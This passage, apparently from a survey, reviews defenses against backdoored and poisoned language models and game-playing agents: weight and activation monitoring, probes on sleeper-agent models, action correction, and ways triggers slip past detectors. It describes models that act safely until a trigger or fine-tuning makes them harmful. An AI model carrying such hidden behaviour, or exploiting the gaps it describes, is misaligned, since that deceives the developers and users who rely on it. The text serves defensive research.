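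Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes the model's decisions more deeply, while SFT creates a shallow association that a defense can break. But the difference in triggers could also explain the result, as in their other comparisons of SFT and RLVR. For example, CleanGen's second model might partly follow the long RLVR instruction, which would make CleanGen less likely to flag the harmful tokens. The four defenses failed even though Guo and colleagues did not design their attack to evade them.

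Boisvert and colleagues tested a defense called Watch the Weights. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, measures how strongly the model's activations align with them on clean data, and flags any task whose alignment falls outside the normal range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so on web tasks its flags could not distinguish attacks from harmless activity. They attribute the false positives to calibration data that did not match the tasks closely enough, so the defense might work better for a developer with representative clean data.

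A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model can also monitor the training. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave safely on release but turn harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. Their defense records the released model's responses to harmful requests, previews each training update and penalizes any that would make those responses less likely. The rate of harmful agent actions fell from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%.

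Fine-tuning rather than a trigger in the input activates these behaviors, so they are not strictly backdoors. The defense also might not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can still refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger.

### Watching a model's activations and actions

Researchers who study game-playing agents have long worked on defenses for users who receive a trained agent and can't retrain it. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues published a defense that cleans the agent's observations. It learns from clean play which patterns normally occur on the screen and removes everything else before the agent sees it. This works when the backdoor's trigger is a white patch in the corner of the screen.

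*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested this defense with a trigger designed to challenge its assumptions. The trigger was a missing tile in Breakout that looked like part of the game, and the cleaning method did not remove it. Running the method also took several days, longer than training the agent. Of the defenses described so far, researchers tested only this one with such a trigger.

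Vyas and colleagues then tried to detect the trigger from the agent's neuron activations instead. They used Ashcraft and Karra's lava task, in which the trigger is an arrangement of lava squares. They recorded the normal activation range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. Their detector flags an episode if too many neurons leave that range. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

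Those rates come from the best of many settings, and choosing that setting required episodes with the trigger, which a real user would not have. Most alarms would also be false where triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine. The detector does not repair the agent, so the user needs a fallback, such as handing control of a car to a human driver. Vyas and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

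Two more recent defenses also correct the agent's actions. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for shifts in the probabilities an agent assigns to its actions and suppress suspicious actions. They report better results than earlier defenses, including in games with several agents. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a method that searches ahead when an action looks suspicious and replaces it with the action that has the best expected outcome. This search suits games with a simulator and a score, but a language model's user seldom has either.

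Activations can reveal backdoors in language models too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read the activations of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The probes ranked cases where the model was about to misbehave above normal cases more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. According to the paper, this result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

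Detecting a trigger inside a model may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they see a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but suppressing those features did not always stop the switch. Intervening on other features, in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could stop it. The researchers found both kinds of features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, but a developer who has been attacked does not know the trigger.
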